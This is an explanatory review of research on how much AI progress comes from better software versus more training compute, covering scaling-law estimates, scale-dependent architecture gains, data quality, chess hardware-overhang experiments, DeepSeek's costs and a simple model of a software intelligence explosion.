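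Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. At the level with the highest rate, xAI's Grok 3 set the first record, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. The line was still very steep when he removed Grok 3, and removing other models one at a time showed that single models did not explain the fast rates in general.

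He also compared two models from the same Chinese developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of improvement of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it used so many more tokens that it cost more to run on the benchmarks, which offset some of the saving in training. Longer reasoning doesn't account for all of that saving, since the two base models, before the later rounds of training, performed about equally well.

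In the comments on Scher's post, one critic argued that a method with such scattered results could not be reliable, and that newer models probably did better on benchmarks partly because developers had trained them for those tests. But the critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. When asked how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model one year later, the critic gave a forecast that amounted to about 13-fold, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

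| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly gain | Interval | Software's share if compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | equation | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated on updated data) | 41% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models, with the slope from 12 | equation | 6× | 1× to 50× (95% intervals across families) | 53% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR time horizons, with the slope from two families | equation | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | 44% |
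| Scher | models from 2023–2025 | cheapest model at each score | 20× (overall view) | 2× to 200× (80%) | measures catch-up |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | review of earlier estimates | judgment | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 59% |

Ho's 10× figure is his best guess for all training, including post-training (the later rounds that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model). His 2024 study left those rounds out, and later studies captured only some of their effect, because developers publish little about the compute they use. He considers the evidence poor and his guess rough.

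Other evidence makes a rate of several times a year plausible but doesn't establish a precise figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard exam-style test, and Ho derives a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025. Scher cites research that found the price of using a model at a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Savings in running a model need not match savings in training one, but he took this finding as a small reason to lower his estimate.

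With compute growing fivefold, Ho's interval of 2× to 50× puts software's share of growth between 30% and 71%. The estimates don't establish whether hardware or software has grown faster, but they do rule out progress coming almost entirely from either one, provided the most extreme version of Whitfill's objection is wrong.

### What separates one model from another

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They allowed for the differences between laboratories that Whitfill had criticised earlier work for ignoring. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, and they fitted this equation:

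log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing. The period effect is progress that all developers share. The company effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, a lasting advantage such as better data or engineering. The remainder is whatever is particular to one model.

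Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period, which ended in September 2023, had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which implies roughly 3.5× a year, close to several of the estimates above.

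There are two reasons not to rely too much on that agreement. First, the effect for the middle period is 0.70, so the equation implies no shared progress between the middle and last periods. Second, the result changes with the sample. Applying the same conversion to the study's separate results for ten major developers gives a gain of about 2× for all their models, 1.7× for the half with less training compute and 51× for the half with more. The gap between the two halves may partly reflect gains that grow with scale, but it also shows that the estimate is unstable.

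Companies differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Models from the same company differ almost as widely, even after allowing for release date. Those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, so a company with good methods evidently doesn't always get their full benefit.

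Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the differences in performance among several factors. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers. Company effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress only 3% to 10%. Shared progress could still be fast, because even a large improvement cannot explain why two models released in the same month differ if everyone adopts it at once.

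For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. The share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. These percentages divide up a level of performance, and the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so they depend on the amount of compute from which the count begins. The change between the two models is easier to interpret:

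| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, compute alone more than accounts for the improvement because, by the study's figures, it grew about 5,000-fold in little more than a year and a half, far faster than the usual four- to fivefold a year. Llama 2 70B is a low starting point, since it took about a twenty-fifth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which was already on the market. The figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is also an outside estimate, and a high one. If compute had grown fivefold a year over the same period, it would contribute about 0.9 points in the equation, against 0.7 for shared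 progress. That is close to the split in the growth calculation at the start of this section.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute estimates came from that source, and still found that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier. They had left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use to answer. When they included them, frontier progress appeared somewhat less dependent on scale.

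The second comparison tracks the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%. Their training compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the reduction. With small developers included, training compute fell close to 8,000-fold. These figures can overstate the reduction, because the usual count of training compute leaves out any larger model that was used to help train the small one. Even so, a modest machine running at a full petaflop/s would have needed about four years to train the earlier model but only a month to train the later one.

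## What the software gains consist of, and why they grow with scale

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives a best guess that better software cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of ten each year. At that rate, six years of progress would cut it by a factor of a million. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3, but Ho points out that the two don't look very different as algorithms, since both are transformers. DeepSeek-V3 adds a mixture of experts and newer versions of some components, but he finds it hard to believe that these changes explain a factor of a million.

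He also thinks that developers may have gained more from better training data than from better algorithms, and that a few inventions may have become more valuable as developers used more compute. In that case, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas is really the growing benefit of old ones.

### Parallel lines and steeper lines

A scaling law becomes a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis is training compute, C. The vertical axis is the part of the loss above the floor E:

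loss − E = A / C^α

The exponent α sets how steeply the line falls. An improvement that lowers A and leaves α unchanged shifts the line to the left, parallel to the old one. The horizontal gap between the two lines is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the same at every scale. If a method of this kind halves the compute needed to match a run of 10^18 FLOP, it also halves the compute needed to match a run of 10^25 FLOP.

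A scale-dependent innovation is one whose gain changes with the amount of compute, usually because it makes the line steeper. Suppose the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂. A run of C FLOP with the new method then matches a run of g × C FLOP with the old one, where

g = constant × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is constant. If α₂ is larger, the gain grows whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

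Most estimates of software progress assume that it reduces compute requirements by the same factor at every scale. In their study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to test this.

### Taking a transformer apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain implied by the trend of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

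The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Modern transformers do this before each block of computation instead of after it. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting the weights, gave 1.67× compared with a simpler rule. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding word order, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function, which transforms the values inside each block, gave 1.17×. Changing how the size of the weight adjustments varies during training made less than 5% difference.

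Together, these gains amounted to less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts that the LSTM would need 21.7 times as much compute as the modern transformer, but it needed only 7.9 times as much. Similarly, a "retro" transformer with four older components was predicted to need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers suggest that components suit the systems around them, just as a Model T engine may perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the retro transformer's figure rises from 1.33× to 2.7× when they use individual training runs instead of fitted lines.

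Adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### The gains that grew

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent, which sets the line's slope, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Newer components therefore barely changed the slope, while switching from LSTMs to transformers made it much steeper.

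With these exponents, the power in the formula is 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39, so the modern transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The advantage also grew within the experiments, where the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The second scale-dependent change is Chinchilla's correction to the rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. The researchers estimated its effect without running an experiment, by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' equation was correct and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice from Kaplan and colleagues. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10^19 FLOP, but a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. The older advice was therefore harmless in small experiments and became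 wasteful as developers trained larger models, although it is unclear how many of them followed it.

Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives these results:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
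| Changes with the same gain at every scale, including experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might give only about a 20× gain, less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law. Software progress was therefore much slower for small models.

A gap of 6.5× remains between 3,360× and 22,000×, which data or untested inventions could explain. The abstract on ICML's website gives a different total, 6,930×, and summaries of the paper's first version quote more than 20,000×, which is a projection for the larger training runs of 2025.

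### Progress compared with what?

If an invention's value grows with compute, the measured rate of software progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, all built with the same recipe, in which compute grows at the historical rate of 4.1× a year.

The gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, so a gain of 1,000× would become 1,630× after one year and about 2,660× after two. A rough calculation using the retro transformer's exponent gives nearly the same yearly growth factor, 4.1^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 1.59. The same models' gain over a dense transformer stays at 2× in all three years, because the researchers assume that experts halve the compute at every scale.

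This affects the equation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, which treats software as improving with time. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025, the equation would still have shown software progress throughout those years. A forecaster could extend that trend and predict savings that current developers would never see, because they all already use transformers.

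### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest models in these experiments took on the order of 10^17 FLOP, so the lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small error in a slope has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by ±25%, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that finding is more secure than the 3,360× figure.

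*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively established. Ho is more cautious, calling the extrapolation heroic and noting that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The comparison could also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

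Their assumption about experts is also doubtful. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), based on more than 300 trained models, reports that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows as a power of compute, and exceeds 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another estimate, of 20×. If these results are right, the series in the example does improve on dense transformers as it grows. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total to about 11,800×, within a factor of two of 22,000×. But part of that advantage may come from better ways of choosing the number of experts, which researchers developed after the study's 2023 cutoff.

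### Advances that need compute and advances that don't

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already drawn a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at high compute.

They first estimated gains from published results. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer reported that the best earlier English-to-German translation system, a combination of several models, took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, while a transformer that did slightly better took 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20×. They put the gain at 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent and estimated a gain of about 1.7×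 for each.

They then tested several changes on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the values a transformer uses to compare tokens. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. FlashAttention runs the full comparison faster on existing chips.

| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
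|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues regard this as support for their classification, since the compute-dependent changes harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one. But neither change produced a gain at either size, so the experiment doesn't show the large benefits that the classification predicts. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Both changes gave the larger model a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the study's definition should mean a gain above 1.

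In the other rows, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.5× to 1.8× when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support a constant gain. The separate gains in this study multiply to nearly the combined gain (1.84 × 1.87 ≈ 3.4). In later experiments, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain fell far short of the product.

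They also disagree about small transformers. Sanderson and colleagues cite speech research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales, but in Gundlach's text experiments, the transformer was already well ahead at 10^15 FLOP.

### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which perform far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though he considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Millidge adds that Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures.

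Millidge also cites spending on Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. This spending shows that developers value data highly, but not how much compute the data saves. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would train models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, using the same compute.

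For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, which a machine running at one petaflop/s would complete in less than three hours, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

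If the separate gains from data and recipes multiplied, changing both would give a gain of about 44×. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. This suggests that the two gains overlap considerably, although Patel and Han conclude that data and recipes hardly interact, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the web pages of 2019. Patel and Han think this is because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might be different on a programming test.

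Some gains from data also shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared about 670 million tokens of unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the text. Larger models can apparently learn something from poor text without it harming what they learn from the rest.

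Mohri and colleagues predict that the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token archive might become the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, so their result is not a reason to stop filtering now. It also concerns the removal of poor text, and doesn't show that new expert-written or artificial data loses its value at scale.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, divides progress into five categories:

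- improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he guesses have saved less than 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer itself
- methods that make long contexts practical, which he considers very important but cannot quantify
- optimisations for particular hardware, such as making better use of each chip
- better data
- changes that add abilities instead of saving compute, such as learning from human feedback and reasoning at length before answering.

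The gains from these optimisations are limited, since a chip's utilisation cannot exceed 100%. They can also be counted twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% utilisation, but after it buys more of them, network delays reduce this to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company may record their work as a software gain of 1.5×, while an outsider attributes the whole increase in computation to the extra chips. Byrnes suspects that such double counting helps explain Dario Amodei's estimate of 4× a year, which over seven years would come to about 16,000×.

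As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from data. He chose these factors because they seemed plausible, and did not measure them. Still, his figures for algorithms and data are fairly close to the 3.7× and 12× that Patel and Han later found in runs of roughly similar size.

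### Why the explanations differ

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to architecture, while Millidge, Patel and Han attribute most of it to data, but they are partly measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary web text, which exam-style training data does little to improve. In a comparison they cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Patel and Han used benchmark scores, which exam-style data can raise considerably. The 22,000× estimate also comes from text prediction, so exam-style data probably explains little of it. Such data could explain much more of the faster yearly rates derived from benchmark scores.

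The small scale of the experiments also favours data over architecture in the results. Patel and Han stress that much research on models has made larger training runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory. Small runs that would have worked anyway don't benefit from this research. Architecture should therefore account for more of the gain at the frontier than in their results, though nobody has published the same experiment at that scale.

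Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which supports the case for data. Scale-dependent innovations that developers already use can't explain this improvement, because their benefit grows only when compute does.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, may have contributed more than any other method to recent progress, but no study has measured how its gains change with compute. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to strengthen, and small models stop improving sooner.

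Even if most past gains grew with scale, that may be because of what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods suited to large training runs because they were increasing their compute. A laboratory that expects to have four times as much compute next year has little reason to search for methods that help only small runs. Academic laboratories, which have much less compute, already do some of the research on such methods.

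## Could a software breakthrough make up for a smaller machine?

Developers made most of the software gains described so far while their machines were also growing, so the record doesn't show what better software alone could do for somebody whose machine stays small. The case that it could do almost everything depends on four claims:

- Algorithms far more efficient than today's exist.
- Researchers can find them without much more computing.
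- The new algorithms would run on present hardware.
- Present hardware is plentiful.

If all four are true, the world has a hardware overhang, meaning existing hardware could support far more capable AI than existing software delivers. One discovery could then cause a sudden jump in ability, because nobody would have to build new machines first.

### Room for better algorithms

The human brain is the best evidence that much better algorithms exist. At Carlsmith's central estimate of its speed, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, one five-hundredth of the computation in a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This comparison leaves out evolution, which had already shaped the brain before birth, but somebody who discovered the method evolution arrived at would not have to repeat the search. The brain is therefore good evidence that an efficient method exists, though it gives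 little reason to think the method would be easy to find.

Chess provides measurements of how far better software can make up for slower hardware. Players and programs have Elo ratings, calculated from their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. Kasparov was rated around 2,850 when he lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, a machine with 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) investigated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, play thousands of games while limiting how many positions it could examine. He concluded that it would reach Kasparov's level on an Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

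A year later he revised this estimate. He had first converted processor speeds into chess speeds indirectly, but *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses published measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old processors. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2006, so the overhang was still roughly ten years. He considers the revised estimate closer to reality.

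The same experiment shows the limits of this advantage. At 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3,302. With 128 times fewer positions, its rating was 2,977, still above Kasparov's, and one more halving reduced it to 2,802. Halving the computing lowered the rating by 14 points at the top of the range and by 335 at the bottom. No algorithm can do much on a very slow machine, and Hippke guesses that future chess programs will never gain more than a factor of a thousand on old hardware.

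In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke also ran the comparison in the other direction. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, while good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running the program. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 63% of the combined gain, within the 50% to 70% he derived from the ratings. He tested only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

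Better hardware would eventually have let a desktop computer play chess at champion level anyway. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, expected that a single redesigned chip examining 30 million positions per second might let a personal computer beat the world champion. His proposal relied on a newer manufacturing process and a better chip design, and did not require a cleverer way of playing.

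### Finding them on a small budget

Part of what Hippke counts as better software came from better hardware. A 1997 computer could have run a modern chess program, but that doesn't mean anybody could have written one with 1997 computers. Stockfish's developers test changes by having versions of the program play thousands of quick games. Since 2020 the program has also used a small neural network, trained on modern machines, to judge positions.

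*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation researchers used to develop 36 improvements to language model pre-training, all used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the training runs described in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

Many of the totals are small. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 11 hours on a machine running at one petaflop/s. Nine of the 36 improvements took negligible compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a long training run. They can still require a large machine. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory across many chips, briefly needed hardware with a combined speed of 50 petaflop/s.

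Barnett then asked what would have happened if regulators had limited researchers' computing power. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is good news for the owner of a small machine, but the count omits failed experiments, unpublished work inside the leading companies, the research that each paper built on, and most of the later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale. It also gives every improvement equal weight, although a few inventions may account for most of the gains. However, researchers with less computing power would probably have used it more carefully, so they might have needed less than Barnett's totals. Among improvements that took more than a negligible amount of computing, the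 amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will be 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would take one petaflop/s machine 32 years.

Small trials can also lead researchers to discard a method that would work better at a larger scale. Suppose a new method is as efficient as the old one at 10^21 FLOP, and its advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. At 10^25 FLOP, the new method would be 33 times as compute-efficient as the old one. But in a trial at 10^19 FLOP, which takes a petaflop/s machine about three hours, it would need nearly six times as much compute as the old one.

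Small experiments also commonly lead researchers to overestimate an idea. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describes many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Researchers can reduce the risk of overestimating or underestimating an idea by training at several small sizes and comparing how quickly performance improves with size, but only a large run can confirm the extrapolation.

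### Running them, and who has the hardware

Hippke's results for neural networks are less encouraging than those for traditional chess programs. Leela Chess Zero, which chooses its moves with a large neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow processor. Older machines may not be able to run its larger networks. Hippke warns that AI may come to depend on features that old hardware lacks, such as large amounts of fast memory. Much of the world's existing hardware would then be useless for AI.

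Still, a factor of two is a modest penalty. Hippke estimates that the trained network would beat Kasparov when running on a 200 MHz Pentium, a machine far too slow to have trained it. Developers also design algorithms around the chips they own, so a method that suits current hardware has an advantage from the start.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at Carlsmith's central estimate each one matches the speed of a brain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a similar estimate from the number of tokens a developer can generate. OpenAI can produce about 10^13 tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one working day. That makes OpenAI's daily output equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about tenfold in either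 direction. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

A few companies control much of the hardware used for AI, and a software breakthrough that works on a small machine will usually work on a large one too. If its advantage grows with scale, the company with the large machine gains more from it. Better software can therefore let somebody with a small machine do what used to require a large one, but it closes the gap with large machines only while the method stays secret.

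### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for computing power in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his argument that AI researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems by hand, but breakthroughs since the 1950s, and more clearly since 2010, have more often come from simple algorithms that could use ever more computing power. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue fits this pattern, as the company's own account, *Deep Blue*, attributes the machine's skill to "brute force computing power".

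Hippke reads the essay as claiming that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less. His own results contradict that claim, since eight years of work on Stockfish were worth a factor of 32. A more defensible reading is itself a claim about algorithms, that the ones that succeed are those that keep improving as computing power grows. The transformer is a good example, because most of its advantage over the LSTM comes from scale.

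The essay expects the winning algorithms to be those that benefit least from running on a small machine. That is discouraging for somebody who has only a small machine, even though the essay doesn't say that algorithms are unimportant.

### Old methods on new machines, and new methods on old ones

Suppose a developer in 2026 has enough chips for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP but knows only the methods of 2012. For text, an LSTM would be a natural choice. Epoch AI extrapolates from trends that Gundlach and colleagues measured and estimates that modern methods are over 20,000× more efficient in total for a run of 10^23 FLOP. The old methods would therefore need about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to match that run. By the same extrapolation, the developer's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce roughly what modern methods achieve with 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about half the training compute of the European Commission's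 example model with 3.8 billion parameters.

The estimate extends almost ten orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM in the experiments, so it is only a rough guide. It is probably also generous, because an LSTM cannot process the tokens of a text in parallel, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. Developers in 2012 also lacked the techniques that now keep very large training runs stable.

Suppose a developer in 2012 has the methods of 2026 but only the 5 × 10^17 FLOP used to train AlexNet. At 20 tokens per parameter, this could train a model with 65 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. Patel and Han found that six years of better data and recipes had the same effect as using about 15 times as much compute, so the result would resemble a run of 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP with 2019 methods. GPT-3 took more than ten thousand times that much. The model would predict text far better than anything else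 in 2012, but it would be useless as an assistant. Epoch AI points out that training a model to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time even with GPT-2, which was over twenty times as large. The developer also couldn't train on a better model's outputs, because there wasn't a better model.

A software breakthrough helps a small machine most when the task needs little compute. The modern methods would have been much more useful in image recognition, for example. Researchers in 2019 could match AlexNet with 1/44 of its compute, so they could have trained a far better classifier with its full budget.

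For text, the old methods on the new cluster come out ahead by a factor of about 80,000 in equivalent modern compute. The new cluster provides a billion times as much computing, while the better methods are equivalent to something like a ten-thousandfold increase. Neither developer gets close to a leading model of 2026.

### DeepSeek

People most often cite DeepSeek as proof that clever software can replace hardware. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in preview four months earlier, and DeepSeek seemed to have used less compute.

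The figure that made headlines, about $5.6 million, is the cost of renting chips for V3's reported 2.8 million chip-hours of training at $2 an hour. According to DeepSeek's technical report, it covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the later training that turned V3 into R1.

Those omissions could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. If DeepSeek divided its compute in the same proportions, V3 would have needed about 28 million chip-hours in total, but nobody outside the company knows the real figure.

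Even the final run was far beyond a small machine, since it kept 2,048 chips busy for about two months.

Ordinary software progress explains part of how DeepSeek caught up. At the tenfold yearly rate that Anson Ho guesses for Epoch AI, the compute needed for a given result falls by a little more than half in four months. At threefold a year, it falls by about 30%. DeepSeek may also have trained its models on the outputs of other companies' models, which would have saved more compute, although Ho notes that this doesn't fully explain how Chinese developers caught up. The case shows that a skilled team with thousands of chips can come close to a company with many more, but it is very weak evidence about what a team with eight chips could do.

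### The software intelligence explosion

So far, human researchers have had to find each improvement. If AI systems could do this work, better software would in effect add researchers, who would improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion, in which this loop rapidly accelerates AI progress while the amount of hardware stays the same, would be the most extreme way for software to make up for hardware.

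The simplest model has two parts. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the total research effort so far. Past research determines efficiency:

A = R^r

Here r is the return to research, so doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The second part is the feedback. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, making them twice as efficient allows twice as many to run, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

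dR/dt = constant × R^r

Each doubling of R takes twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce doing it is 2^r times as large.

| Return to research, r | Growth of the workforce when R doubles | Time for the next doubling of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2× | the same |
| 2 | 4× | half as long |

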